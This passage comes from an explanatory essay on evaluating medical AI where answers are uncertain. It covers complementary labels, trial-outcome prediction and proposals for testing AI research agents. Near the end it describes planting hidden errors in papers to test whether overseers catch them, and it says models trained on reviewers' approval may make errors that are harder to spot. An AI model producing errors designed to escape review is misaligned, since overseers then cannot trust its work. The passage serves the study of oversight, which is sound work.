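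Yin and colleagues tested complementary labels on exam questions and on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease. Combining these labels with a few ordinary ones generally gave estimates close to those from the full answer key. They also used the labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining language models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones. But they generated the complementary labels from known answers, so the experiments did not test whether real specialists make mistakes when providing them.

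If the answer that specialists reject is actually correct in 5% of cases, a perfect model will choose the rejected answer 5% of the time. With four options, its estimated accuracy will be 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%, because the formula multiplies the specialists' error rate by K − 1. If cardiologists all fail to recognise an unusual form of heart disease, detecting it will lower a model's estimated accuracy.

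The method also requires a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. A plan for the 87-year-old doesn't fit that format, because several drugs and doses interact. A geriatrics expert might still rule out a higher dose of furosemide, which would be useful even without agreement on the best plan.

### Outcomes and trials as delayed labels

Some tasks, such as forecasting, can't be graded at first, but anyone can grade them once the outcome is known. Obermeyer's network learned from death certificates, which supply labels of this kind. Kaul and Khurshid recommend training medical AI on long-term patient records that include both treatments and later outcomes. Among the general-purpose medical models they surveyed, only small ones trained entirely on health records had such data.

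Patient records don't show what would have happened to a patient on another treatment. Doctors also tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a model could learn that the drugs cause deaths. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment. Kaul and Khurshid therefore propose testing models on their ability to predict the results of past trials.

Such a test could identify a model that understands treatment better than any clinician, because its predictions are scored against trial results. It would need trials published after the end of the model's training data, or the model might remember the results. Trials can also be too small, lose participants or exclude people with several illnesses. They measure average effects, so a model could predict their results perfectly and still choose a poor treatment for an unusual patient.

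Bowkis and colleagues make a similar proposal for testing AI research agents. Researchers would give an agent the notes and code from a finished project that isn't in its training data, and compare the agent's continuation with what the original team did. They also suggest testing non-experts on tasks that experts can grade, as in sandwiching.

In another of their proposals, one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. The first team knows where the errors are, so the second can be scored even if the research itself has no answer key. A medical version could plant mistakes in treatment plans and measure what share the doctors catch. Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a model makes after long training on reviewers' approval, so doctors would probably catch no more than that share of the model's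 own errors.
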